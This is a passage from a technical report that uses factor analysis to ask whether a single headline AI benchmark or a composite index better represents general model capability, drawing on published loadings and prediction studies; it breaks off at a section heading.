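With complete results for only forty AI models, a correlation of .16, as in battery A, has a standard error of about .16, so the estimated loadings would be little more than guesses. The standard error for a correlation in battery B would be about .08.

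Choosing the wrong benchmark does little harm if the loadings are nearly equal. It matters when one benchmark is much better than the rest and the sample is too small to identify it. The highest estimated loading is also likely to be too high, since chance error may have put that benchmark first. An analyst should therefore estimate its loading again with AI models that were not used to select it.

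An equally weighted composite avoids this choice. DiStefano and colleagues note that simple sums are generally considered more stable across samples than scores weighted by a factor model. However, a poor benchmark then counts as much as a good one.

### Single-item measures in survey research

Marketing researchers have had a related dispute about whether one survey question can replace several. Bergkvist and Rossiter (2007), in *The predictive validity of multiple-item versus single-item measures of the same constructs*, tested four print advertisements and found that a single question about the advertisement predicted attitudes to the brand as well as a set of questions did. In *Measure Twice and Cut Once*, Kamakura objected that both attitudes were measured in the same survey at the same time. Bergkvist (2015) replied to the criticisms in *Appropriate use of single-item measures is here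 to stay*. Spector, in *Single-Item Measures Are Better Than You Think*, describes a later project in which most of 91 single-item measures performed well. But Bergkvist and Rossiter recommended single questions only where people easily and uniformly understand both the object being rated and the attribute, as with liking an advertisement. General capability fits that description poorly because it covers everything from mathematics to computer use.

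Bergkvist and Rossiter also cite a calculation by Drolet and Morrison for questions whose errors correlate .60 with one another. Two such questions provide as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and an infinite number provide only as much as 1.67. The unique parts of benchmarks that share a harness or a question format may also be correlated, although the factor model assumes they are not. If so, adding more of these benchmarks to a composite would improve it much less than the figures for batteries A and B suggest.

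## How strongly AI benchmarks load on a common factor

In published factor analyses, a typical AI benchmark has a loading of about .70 to .87 on the general factor. In a battery of ten, a single benchmark reproduces the correlations better than a composite only if the loadings are about .33 or lower. Real batteries are therefore much closer to battery B than to battery A, and the composite usually reproduces the correlations better. The exceptions are narrow factors that only a few benchmarks measure. This report calculated the thresholds, determinacy coefficients and error totals below from published loadings and correlations.

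### Ten benchmarks and one factor

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report the most complete set of recent loadings in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They applied principal axis factoring, which estimates loadings from the variance that benchmarks share, to the scores of 156 AI models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor met this criterion, and it explained 75% of the total variance.

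| Benchmark | Content | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | .943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | .926 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | .922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | .875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | .870 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | .861 |
| Terminal Bench | Tasks on a computer's command line | .834 |
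| MMLU Pro | Broad academic knowledge | .825 |
| τ-Bench | Conversations with users | .818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very difficult academic questions | .768 |

For these loadings, S is 36.8 and ρ is .99. Any two sets of factor scores consistent with the loadings must correlate at .95 or higher, so factor score indeterminacy is a minor problem in this battery.

GPQA Diamond is the natural choice for a single indicator. It correlates .94 with the factor and would rank two randomly chosen AI models correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 95% for the best composite. It is a good measure, but it reproduces the correlations between benchmarks much less accurately than the composite does. For example, the factor implies a correlation of .85 between LiveCodeBench and SciCode, while the composite implies .88 and GPQA Diamond implies .76. Across all pairs of benchmarks, the sum of squared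 errors is .04 for the composite and .48 for GPQA Diamond.

The composite's result depends partly on the size of the battery. If the battery contained only GPQA Diamond, τ-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, with the same loadings, GPQA Diamond alone would have a smaller error than the composite (.01 compared with .02).

A benchmark's prominence is a poor guide to its loading. Humanity's Last Exam attracts a lot of attention, but it has the lowest loading of the ten and would order only about 78% of pairs correctly. This may be because weaker AI models all score close to zero on it, so it cannot separate them. The differences at the top of the table are too small to show which benchmark is best. With 156 independent cases, a correlation of .85 has a standard error of about .02, which is also the gap between first and third place.

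### Taking out the size of the AI model

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a much larger sample of 4,395 openly available AI models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It analyzed their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning problems. The mean rank correlation between subtasks was .64, which would correspond to loadings of .80 if every subtask had the same loading. Individual correlations ranged from .11 to .93, so the real loadings must differ considerably.

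These models had from under one billion to over 140 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, which could produce much of the correlation. To remove this effect, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted each subtask score from the logarithm of a model's parameter count. The differences between actual and predicted scores still had a mean correlation of .48, which implies loadings of about .69.

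The composite would do better in both cases, because the threshold for 19 benchmarks is .24. Its correlation with the factor falls only from .99 to .97. Relying on one subtask leads to a greater loss, with the chance of ordering two AI models correctly falling from about 80% to 74%.

Whether to control for model size depends on the question. A company that can only run AI models of a certain size needs to know how well a benchmark separates models of that size, so the lower loading, after controlling for size, is the relevant one. But if larger models are more capable in general, controlling for size also removes real differences in capability. A correlation between the factor and size does not show that the factor is an artefact.

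Kearns is more sceptical. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, the first accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together (the communal variance). In Kearns's alternative, which makes capabilities depend on size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. In the thesis, Kearns describes this as removing a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for size.

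The results do not really support this explanation, because the alternative also transforms the scores to allow for an S-shaped relationship with capability. When Kearns applied the transformation without allowing for size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost the same as before. The transformation, rather than the allowance for size, therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor. How dominant a general factor looks can depend on the assumed shape of the curve relating scores to capability, as distances on the ECI do.

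### Correlations within and across subjects

Benchmarks could also correlate highly because several of them test the same subject. Epoch AI checked this by sorting benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median rank correlation was .79 for pairs in the same category and .68 for pairs in different categories.

If these medians held for every pair of benchmarks, the correlation of .68 would come from a general factor with loadings of .82, and the extra .11 within categories would come from a group factor with loadings of .33. General capability would account for 68% of a benchmark's variance and specialised skill in its category, such as mathematics or coding, for 11%, leaving 21% unique to the benchmark.

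These figures are rough because some pairs of benchmarks have only five AI models in common. With five models, an observed correlation of .73 is compatible with true values from about −.4 to almost 1. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any single correlation, but the pairs are not independent because they reuse the same AI models.

The correlations between individual benchmarks and the ECI had a median of .90 but ranged from .46 to .96. Each benchmark is an input to the index, which pushes these figures up, so .46 is strikingly low. Someone who picked a headline benchmark without checking its correlation could end up with a poor proxy for the index.

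### Two earlier studies

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested whether AI models' abilities are structured like those psychologists describe in people. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Their main sample contained 591 models.

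Kearns reports that a model with a general factor and one smaller factor, for reading and subject knowledge combined, fit acceptably, but the four-ability model did not. The general factor had a mean loading of .81 and explained 65.6% of the variance.

The tests correlated .73 on average, which would imply loadings of about .85 if a single factor produced all the correlations. The estimated mean loading is lower because the smaller factor produced some of the correlations. Loadings inferred from an average correlation, including those above for Kearns's data, may therefore be slightly too high.

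Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had much less data in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, with only 29 AI models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The factors explained 82% of the variance and correlated between .22 and .51 with one another. But the fit was poor. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was .26, and researchers usually accept values up to .10.

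BBQ, a benchmark designed to detect social bias, had a loading of 1.01 on the study's reasoning factor. With correlated factors, a loading is a regression weight and can exceed 1 without being a Heywood case. But BBQ's communality is about .98, which would make a bias test a nearly perfect measure of what the three factors explain. Chance is a more likely explanation, because the study had 29 AI models and 27 tasks, and Thomson warned about apparently perfect tests when there are almost as many tests as people.

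The table compares the studies, but only the first row uses individual loadings. The other rows assume equal loadings and a single factor, which is a considerable simplification for Burnell's data.

| Source | AI models | Benchmarks or tasks | Typical loading | Threshold | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | .86 | .33 | .99 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | .80 | .24 | .99 |
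| Kearns, size removed | 4,395 | 19 | .69 | .24 | .97 |
| Epoch AI, across categories | At least 5 per pair | 15 | .82 | .27 | .98 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | .81 | .30 | .98 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | .75 | .20 | .99 |

The loadings are so far above the thresholds that moderate errors in the loadings would not change the result. A single benchmark would outperform the composite only if it were much better than all the others, and these studies show no evidence of a gap that large.

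### Why the number of factors varies

Researchers have reported between one and eight factors in AI benchmark scores. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight in the scores of 60 AI models on 44 tasks. The counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding when to stop adding factors.

Most of these rules use *eigenvalues*, which measure the variance each successive component accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variance. Under Kaiser's rule, an analyst keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Maimon and colleagues combined this rule with a target of 85% of the variance. Kaiser's rule is very permissive when there are almost as many tasks as AI models. If 60 AI models had random scores on 44 unrelated tasks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1, and the largest would be about 3.4.

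Parallel analysis takes this into account, but its result depends on sample size. The largest random eigenvalue is about 1.6 for 156 AI models and ten benchmarks, but only 1.14 for 4,395 AI models and 19 subtasks. A small factor could therefore pass in Kearns's larger sample and fail in the smaller sample of Haznitrama and colleagues. Burnell's team instead used the Hull method, which weighs the fit of each solution against its complexity.

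Benchmark scores can have one dominant factor even when an analysis finds several. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor accounted for almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allowed up to three. The same data can therefore support a claim of one general ability or of three distinct ones, depending on whether the analyst considers the size of the largest factor or the number of factors that exceed chance.

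Rotation can hide a dominant factor. Suppose three mathematics benchmarks and three coding benchmarks all load .80 on a general factor, and a second factor separates the two subjects, with loadings of .30 for mathematics and −.30 for coding. The general factor accounts for 88% of the common variance. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the mathematics benchmarks load .78 on one factor and .35 on the other, and the coding benchmarks do the reverse. Each factor now accounts for half of the common variance, although the correlations between the benchmarks are the same.

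Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and pushes each one toward having a few high loadings. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that such a rotation spreads a strong general factor across artificially independent ones. The eight factors Maimon and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a strong general factor.

The choice of AI models also affects which factors a study finds. In Burnell's sample, some models had gone through instruction tuning, which trains them to follow requests, and others had not. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of .44) but worse at language modelling (−.50), and this difference in training helped to separate the two factors. Maimon's sample contained only instruction-tuned models, so the same difference could not separate the factors there.

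A battery can only reveal factors that several of its benchmarks share. Burnell's battery included four tests of language modelling, so language modelling could appear as a factor. With only one such test, it would have been part of that test's unique variance. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks that cover many subjects, but rarely more than two or three cover the same subject, which favours finding a single factor.

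The same team also gave ten AI models a set of visual puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a well-known human intelligence test. Scores on the puzzles correlated only .09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. A battery with several such tests might have a second factor for visual reasoning, but with only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −.6 and .7.

The correlation between a coding test and a knowledge test can vary greatly from one study to another. The loadings in the ten-benchmark battery imply a correlation of .76 between LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), HumanEval, an older coding test, correlated only .04 with MMLU-Pro. The same study found that the first principal component of five benchmarks, including HumanEval, captured 90% of the variance among 19 AI models. Those five did not include MMLU-Pro, and a battery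 that did could have shown a much weaker common factor.

### Narrow factors where one benchmark could win

A single benchmark is most likely to stand in for a factor that few tasks measure, and Maimon and colleagues' eight-factor solution has several such factors. The table shows the number of salient loadings on each factor at the lenient cut-off of .40 and the strict cut-off of .70. These counts are minimums, because Maimon and colleagues list only the strongest loadings for each factor.

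To compare errors, the calculation treats the tasks with listed loadings of at least .40 as a separate one-factor battery. The results are approximate because this ignores the tasks' loadings on other factors.

| Factor | Loadings of .40 or more | Loadings of .70 or more | Highest loading | Squared error, composite | Squared error, single benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | 9 | 9 | .86 | .09 | 1.65 |
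| Entailment and bias | 5 | 3 | .92 | .05 | .07 |
| Long documents | 8 | 8 | .88 | .08 | .99 |
| Truthful instruction following | 2 | 1 | .77 | .10 | 0 |
| Specialised knowledge | 5 | 2 | .84 | .12 | .15 |
| Social and ethical judgment | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Precision and fidelity | 3 | 1 | .78 | .13 | .01 |
| Graduate-level reasoning | 4 | 0 | .68 | .30 | .05 |

The composite does clearly better than the single benchmark on the two broad factors and slightly better on the two factors with five salient loadings. The single benchmark does better on the three factors with two to four salient loadings, but its advantage on truthful instruction following is uninformative because that factor has only two tasks, which makes a single indicator exact by construction.

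SQuALity, a test of summarising long documents, has the highest loading on the precision and fidelity factor, at .78. The other two tasks load only .49 and .41, and SQuALity reproduces even the correlation between those two better than the composite does. It correlates .78 with the factor, compared with .82 for the composite, so using SQuALity alone loses little validity. On graduate-level reasoning, GPQA also reproduces the correlations better than the composite does, but the loss in validity is larger, since GPQA correlates .68 with the factor and the composite correlates .77.

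These results suggest that one benchmark could represent a narrow ability reasonably well if that ability is real, but some of the eight may not be. No listed task has a salient loading on the social and ethical judgment factor, whose strongest loadings are −.35 and −.34, so its name describes very little. With 60 AI models, even an ordinary correlation of .40 has a standard error of about .11, so several of the loadings that define the narrow factors could easily fall below the cut-off in another sample.

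To test the eight factors, Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the AI models five times, and every factor reappeared at an angle of less than 14° to the original. This test is fairly weak, because every model in the reduced samples was also in the full one. In a stricter test on a separate leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, they split the models into two non-overlapping groups and analysed each separately. The first three of six factors were stable, but the fifth and sixth differed by more than 70° between the groups. The smallest factors, where a single benchmark could win, are also the least likely to reappear.

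A benchmark's loading also depends on the analysis. GPQA loads .68 on one of Maimon's narrow factors, while its Diamond subset loads .94 on the general factor found by Haznitrama and colleagues. The first analysis spread the common variance over eight factors and the second put all of it into one, so the two loadings measure different things. A developer who quotes a loading should therefore also say how many factors the analysis had and which AI models and benchmarks it covered.

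### Old and new AI models in one sample

Mixing old and new AI models in a sample can produce high loadings even if there is no common factor within either generation. Suppose six benchmarks are completely uncorrelated within each of two generations, but the newer generation scores two standard deviations higher on all of them. In a sample with equal numbers of both, every pair of benchmarks correlates .50 and every loading is .71. One factor fits perfectly, but it only reflects which generation an AI model belongs to.

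If a common factor already exists within each generation, mixing generations strengthens it. Let V be the variance of the factor in the mixed sample, where its variance within one generation is 1. If the unique variances stay the same, then

new loading² = λ²V / (λ²V + 1 − λ²)

If two equally large generations have average factor scores four standard deviations apart, V equals 5. In battery A, the loadings then rise from .40 to .70 and ρ rises from .73 to .92. The loadings now exceed .45, the threshold for six benchmarks, so the composite reproduces the correlations better than a single benchmark does. But one benchmark still ranks two AI models of the same generation correctly only 63% of the time.

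Epoch AI notes that the AI models with results for METR's time horizon range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only AI models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks.

The formula also applies when models differ less in capability. Suppose a buyer is choosing among leading AI models whose factor scores have half the standard deviation of those in the sample of 156 (V = .25). GPQA Diamond's loading would fall from .94 to .82 and that of Humanity's Last Exam from .77 to .51, while the best composite would still correlate .95 with the factor. A headline benchmark is therefore least dependable for comparing close competitors, even though people most often use one to pick a winner among such models.

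### AI models are not a random sample

The usual standard errors assume independent draws from a population. Human participants in a study roughly meet this assumption, but AI models often do not, because many are slightly modified copies of others.

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 AI models from a public leaderboard and used a clustering method to remove near-duplicates, which left 2,680. Removing one more duplicate and 264 AI models that had disappeared from the site left 2,415. They then created two smaller samples, one of 1,599 by judging how distinct the AI models were and one of 591 by excluding AI models with similar names and the same number of parameters. All three samples gave very similar results, which is reassuring about the loadings, although the smaller samples were subsets of the largest.

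Copies make a study less precise than its sample size implies, even when they leave its loadings unchanged. If Kearns's 4,395 AI models were eleven copies each of about 400 distinct models, the correlations would be the same as for the 400 alone, but the standard error of a correlation of .64 would be about .03, not the .01 implied by the full count. In practice, some AI models have many more derivatives than others, so popular families also influence the loadings more.

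Parallel analysis has the same weakness. It compares the real data with random data in which every row is independent, so a group of closely related AI models can produce a factor that passes the test but mainly reflects their common origin.

Removing duplicates would not create a well-defined population. Kearns notes that companies may release only the AI models that did well in internal tests, and that the set of available models changes much faster than a human population does. The spread of model sizes in a sample also depends partly on what developers chose to build. A larger sample from the same leaderboard would give more precise estimates of the loadings for that collection, but the loadings could still be different for the next AI models released.

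## Predicting a benchmark left out of the index

Most comparisons between a headline benchmark and a composite use estimated loadings, so they depend on the factor model being right. Predicting a left-out benchmark is a test that doesn't require knowing the factor. An analyst predicts the benchmark's scores from the other benchmarks and compares the predictions with AI models' actual scores. Leaving the benchmark out of the index also avoids correlating it partly with itself, which would inflate the correlation. In the published tests, an index of many benchmarks usually predicts better than a single benchmark, and several dimensions predict slightly better than one index.

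### What one factor implies for prediction

If the one-factor model holds, the share of the left-out benchmark's variance that a predictor explains is

R² = λ² × r²

λ is the left-out benchmark's loading on the factor, and r is the predictor's correlation with the factor. The table applies the formula to batteries A and B, using an equally weighted composite of the given number of benchmarks. These figures, and others below that combine published numbers, are this report's own calculations.

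| Benchmarks used to predict | Battery A | Battery B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 52% |
| 2 | 4% | 61% |
| 3 | 6% | 64% |
| 5 | 8% | 67% |
| 11 | – | 70% |
| The factor itself | 16% | 72% |

In battery A, five benchmarks predict three times as much of the left-out benchmark's variance as one does, even though a single benchmark reproduces the correlations better there. In battery B, five benchmarks come within about five points of the limit.

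According to the formula, the predictor with the highest r is the best one for every target, so an exception is evidence against the one-factor model. If one benchmark predicts a particular target better than a good composite does, either the result is due to chance or the benchmark and the target share something besides the factor. Similarly, if the battery has only one dimension, several factors should not predict better than a well-weighted index.

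An analyst can also choose a headline benchmark by how well it predicts the others. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied which benchmarks to run on a new AI model to predict its other scores. The squared correlation between two benchmarks is the share of variance in one that the other explains, so the best single benchmark is the one whose squared correlations with the others have the largest sum. With one factor and at least three benchmarks, this is always the benchmark with the highest loading on that factor.

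With more than one factor, the choice of benchmark depends on which subjects the battery tests more than once. In Smola's example, the battery has three nearly identical chemistry tests, and the method picks one of them first because it predicts the other two so well. Composites have a similar weakness. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their index.

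### Economic benchmarks on one leaderboard

In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Zhu of the University of Oxford tested whether economic benchmarks, which are based on paid work, measure anything a general index misses. Four of the study's twelve benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (using tools to help a simulated customer). The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions.

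The scores came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each an AI model with a particular reasoning setting, and 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu set four hypotheses and their thresholds in advance. File timestamps show that Zhu saved the plan 59 minutes before capturing the data, although timestamps are weaker evidence than a public registration.

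| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5%, met |
| The dominant factor follows release date | R² of at least .30 | .505, met |
| Removing the effect of release date weakens it | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, not met |
| The economic benchmarks form their own factor | Parallel analysis retains such a factor | Only one factor retained, not met |
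| Several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one index | Interval above zero and most targets improve | Error falls by .037, met |

The second and third rows are two parts of one hypothesis. The near miss in the third row means little, because the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Keeping only one configuration of each AI model left 89 cases and gave a drop of 24.1 points.

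The evidence for a single factor was clearer. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above its parallel analysis threshold of 1.79, while the second was .91, below its threshold of 1.57. By this test, the economic benchmarks measured the same general factor as the others.

Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven. Zhu fitted the predictors on four-fifths of the configurations and tested them on the rest, re-estimating the factors each time so that the test configurations could not influence the factors.

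| Predictor | Variance explained in the economic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Mean of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven | 81% |

In the formal comparison, the three factors had a lower squared error than the mean index. With each target scaled to a variance of 1, the reduction was .037 (95% interval .019 to .055), about a sixth of the error that the index left. Prediction improved for all four targets, though the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, averaging .048, so it is not specific to paid work.

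The result for the mean index is almost exactly what a one-factor model would predict. The twelve benchmarks had an average rank correlation of .79, which would correspond to equal loadings of .89. With those loadings, the mean of eleven benchmarks should explain 77% of the variance in the twelfth, and even the true factor could explain only 79%. A single benchmark would explain about 62%. Zhu did not test single benchmarks, but this estimate suggests that replacing the index with one of them would reduce the variance explained by about 15 points, compared with the gain of only four points from replacing it with three factors.

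### What the extra factors add

The three factors did slightly better than one factor should be able to, which suggests the battery has some further structure. Better weights are unlikely to explain the difference, because using ideal weights instead of equal ones would improve predictions by less than one percentage point in the ten-benchmark battery of Haznitrama and colleagues, which came from the same leaderboard.

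The shape of the score scales is a more serious possibility. Scores on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, are bunched near zero, with a few configurations far above the rest. If such a benchmark has a curved relationship with the others, a linear method may need a second factor to approximate the curve, even if only one capability underlies the scores. A transformation that stretches scores near 0% and 100% raised the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 91.8%, so much of the apparent extra structure may come from the scales. Zhu ran the prediction test only on untransformed scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain after the transformation.

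The gain also depends on the prediction method. It appeared with the two linear methods, ridge regression and elastic net. With methods that combine many decision trees, squared error was larger for the three factors than for the index, by .23 with random forests and .18 with gradient boosting. The plan did not specify a primary method. Zhu used ridge regression because it had the lowest error with both sets of predictors.

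The reversal probably occurs because a decision tree splits the data on one input at a time. The mean index provides general capability as a single input, but with three factor scores the tree has to reconstruct it from several inputs, which is difficult with only 96 cases. This explanation is untested, and the advantage of using several factors is so far limited to linear methods.

The test also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors. The battery included Terminal-Bench Hard, which is even more closely related to Terminal-Bench v2.1. Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test. It would have shown whether academic and programming benchmarks alone can predict performance on work-like tasks.

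### A "first factor" that is not general capability

The study includes another predictor, labelled "first factor", which explained only 11% of the variance. A reader could easily take this to mean that the general factor predicts almost nothing. They might also conclude that three factors are much better than one, since the squared error falls by more than .70 when going from one factor to three.

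However, this predictor is one of three correlated factors, not the general factor, and the scoring formula for the prediction test leaves out the correlations between them. The resulting score is close to the part of that factor that the other two can't predict. Since all three factors reflect general capability, the score leaves out most of it.

The omission does not harm the three-factor predictor, because a regression on all three scores can add the shared part back. The mean index is the proper baseline for comparing one dimension with several.

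### A benchmark that nearly is a factor

Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark. The three-factor solution then has one factor for agentic and work-like tasks, one for academic knowledge, and a small one for physics and hard reasoning. CritPt loads .99 on the small factor, which makes it close to the perfect test that Spearman proposed in 1929. Humanity's Last Exam comes next at .49, followed by τ³-Banking at .38, and no other benchmark exceeds .20.

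Someone who wanted scores on this factor could use CritPt alone and lose almost no information. Wilson's reply would then apply, because "physics and hard reasoning" would be little more than another name for a CritPt score.

There are good reasons to doubt the factor, though. Parallel analysis retained only one factor, so the three-factor solution is exploratory. The published figures also imply a communality of about 1 for CritPt, a borderline Heywood case. Because most configurations score near zero on CritPt, its correlations depend heavily on the few that do well.

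Because the factors are correlated, each of these loadings shows only how a benchmark depends on one factor while the others stay fixed. GPQA Diamond loads only .04 on the physics factor but correlates about .73 with it, because the physics factor correlates .72 with the academic one. CritPt is a nearly pure measure of the physics factor, so even with the effect of release date removed, it would still predict about half of the variance in GPQA Diamond.

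As with BBQ in Burnell's study, a loading above 1 is not in itself an error. Terminal-Bench v2.1 loads 1.01 on the agentic factor and −.12 on the academic one. If those two factors correlate at .70, roughly as the other pairs do, its communality is about .90, well below the limit of 1. CritPt is closer to that limit, even though its loading is only .99.

### One benchmark against an index in predicting the time horizon

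Ho and colleagues made the most direct comparison between single benchmarks and a composite. Their composite predicted the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR with an R² of .85, while the median for 18 single benchmarks was .62. METR's results provide an outside check because they were not an input to the composite.

GPQA Diamond was above the median, at .75. The paper by Ho and colleagues gives .85 for the composite, but an online summary of it gives .753, which would put the composite level with GPQA Diamond.

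These results closely match the loadings from factor analysis. Under the one-factor formula, the ratio of two R² values equals the ratio of the predictors' squared correlations with the factor. If the composite measures the factor almost perfectly, GPQA Diamond's R² implies a loading of about .94, the same as in Haznitrama and colleagues' battery. The median benchmark's R² implies a loading of about .85, as in battery B. The samples differ, so the close match is partly luck.

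Six of the 18 benchmarks did better than the composite, but none shared more than 13 AI models with the time horizon data. With 13 models, a predictor whose true R² is .85 could easily have an observed R² anywhere between .57 and .95. Some of the 18 benchmarks would therefore probably beat the composite by chance, and picking the winner afterwards would exaggerate its accuracy.

SWE-Bench Verified and LiveBench had negative values, meaning their predictions were worse than always guessing the average. This is surprising for SWE-Bench Verified, because it consists of software problems and METR also measures time horizon on software tasks. Similar content does not guarantee good predictions when few AI models have results on both.

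The later analysis *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even better fit for a composite, with an R² above .99 for the logarithm of the time horizon. It uses Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal benchmarks, with values read off a published plot. But this R² measures how well the line fits the results used to draw it, not how accurately it predicts new ones. One developer's successive models also tend to improve steadily, so many measures that rise over time would fit well.

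The same analysis predicted that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 40.3-hour tasks half of the time. The longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours, so METR could not have checked this prediction without adding longer tasks.

The scores of the most capable AI models are generally harder to predict than a fit to older models suggests. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compares 11 methods for estimating a benchmark score from a sample of its questions. The methods were markedly less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them. Predicting one benchmark from another is a different task, but it also assumes that new models resemble old ones.

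### Five benchmarks instead of one

A small set of benchmarks can recover much of what a large collection measures. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, though only 23.3% of the possible scores were available. They hid some of the known scores, predicted them using different numbers of factors, and got the best predictions with two.

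They then searched for five benchmarks that would predict the rest. The best set was GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. That figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the set and measured its error on the same table of scores. In a separate test on 27 new AI models, each predicted only from data that predated its release, five known scores gave a median error of 4.83 points.

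Predictions with an error of four or five points can tell a strong AI model from a weak one but often can't separate close competitors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the predictions put 92.1% of pairs in the right order, but this figure allows a margin of five points in the true scores.

How well a few benchmarks can predict the others depends on how varied the collection is. Smola counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance in three tables of scores.

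| Scores | AI models | Benchmarks or tasks | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the knowledge test MMLU | 5,452 | 57 | 2 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 263 | 56 | 6 |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 118 | 114 | 8 |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos reached 90% with two factors, but only among groups of AI models and benchmarks with no missing results. Those groups contain the most popular benchmarks, which may be more alike than those in the whole collection. Smola analysed an earlier version of their data and judged that too few AI models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

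### What one index leaves out

The errors of a one-number index follow a pattern. Epoch AI extracted the general component from the data behind the ECI and found a second component, which it named "Claudiness". This component has positive weights on agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (.42) and OSWorld (.35), and negative weights on video understanding (−.35), visual physics (−.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−.26). The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

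The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. The analysis also filled in each missing score from the five most similar AI models, which tends to make the data look more regular than they are. But Epoch AI does not dismiss the component as noise, because it matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

Epoch AI uses this result to consider why benchmarks correlate. Under its "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks. Under its "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce similar correlations. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not bring equal strength in advanced mathematics.

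If the contingent explanation is right, a headline benchmark predicts other scores only as long as developers keep improving all capabilities together. A developer who concentrated on the headline benchmark could raise its score without the usual gains elsewhere, and predictions of other scores based on the old correlations would then be too high.

Subject-specific indexes make the pattern easier to see. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but estimates a model's capability only from benchmarks in one subject. In its example, a model with 160 for mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Since the overall figure already includes the mathematics results, the gap between mathematics and everything else is larger than five points.

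Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that, across most generations, Claude models have done better in software engineering than expected from their general index. They have done worse in mathematics, but that gap may be closing. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics index was within one point of the general index.

An index can also miss a subject that few of its benchmarks cover. The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate index. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised AI model may likewise get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field.

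A four-axis extension of the ECI from 2026 gives each AI model separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering benchmarks. It also includes human test-takers. Most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single overall score cannot rank people and these models correctly on both.

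The four-axis version predicts left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional index fitted to the same data. However, only 6% of the possible results were available, and repeated runs found different axes until the analysts added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. The improvement is probably larger than it would be for AI models alone, because the comparison includes humans, who have very different strengths.

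## How a benchmark's loading changes over time

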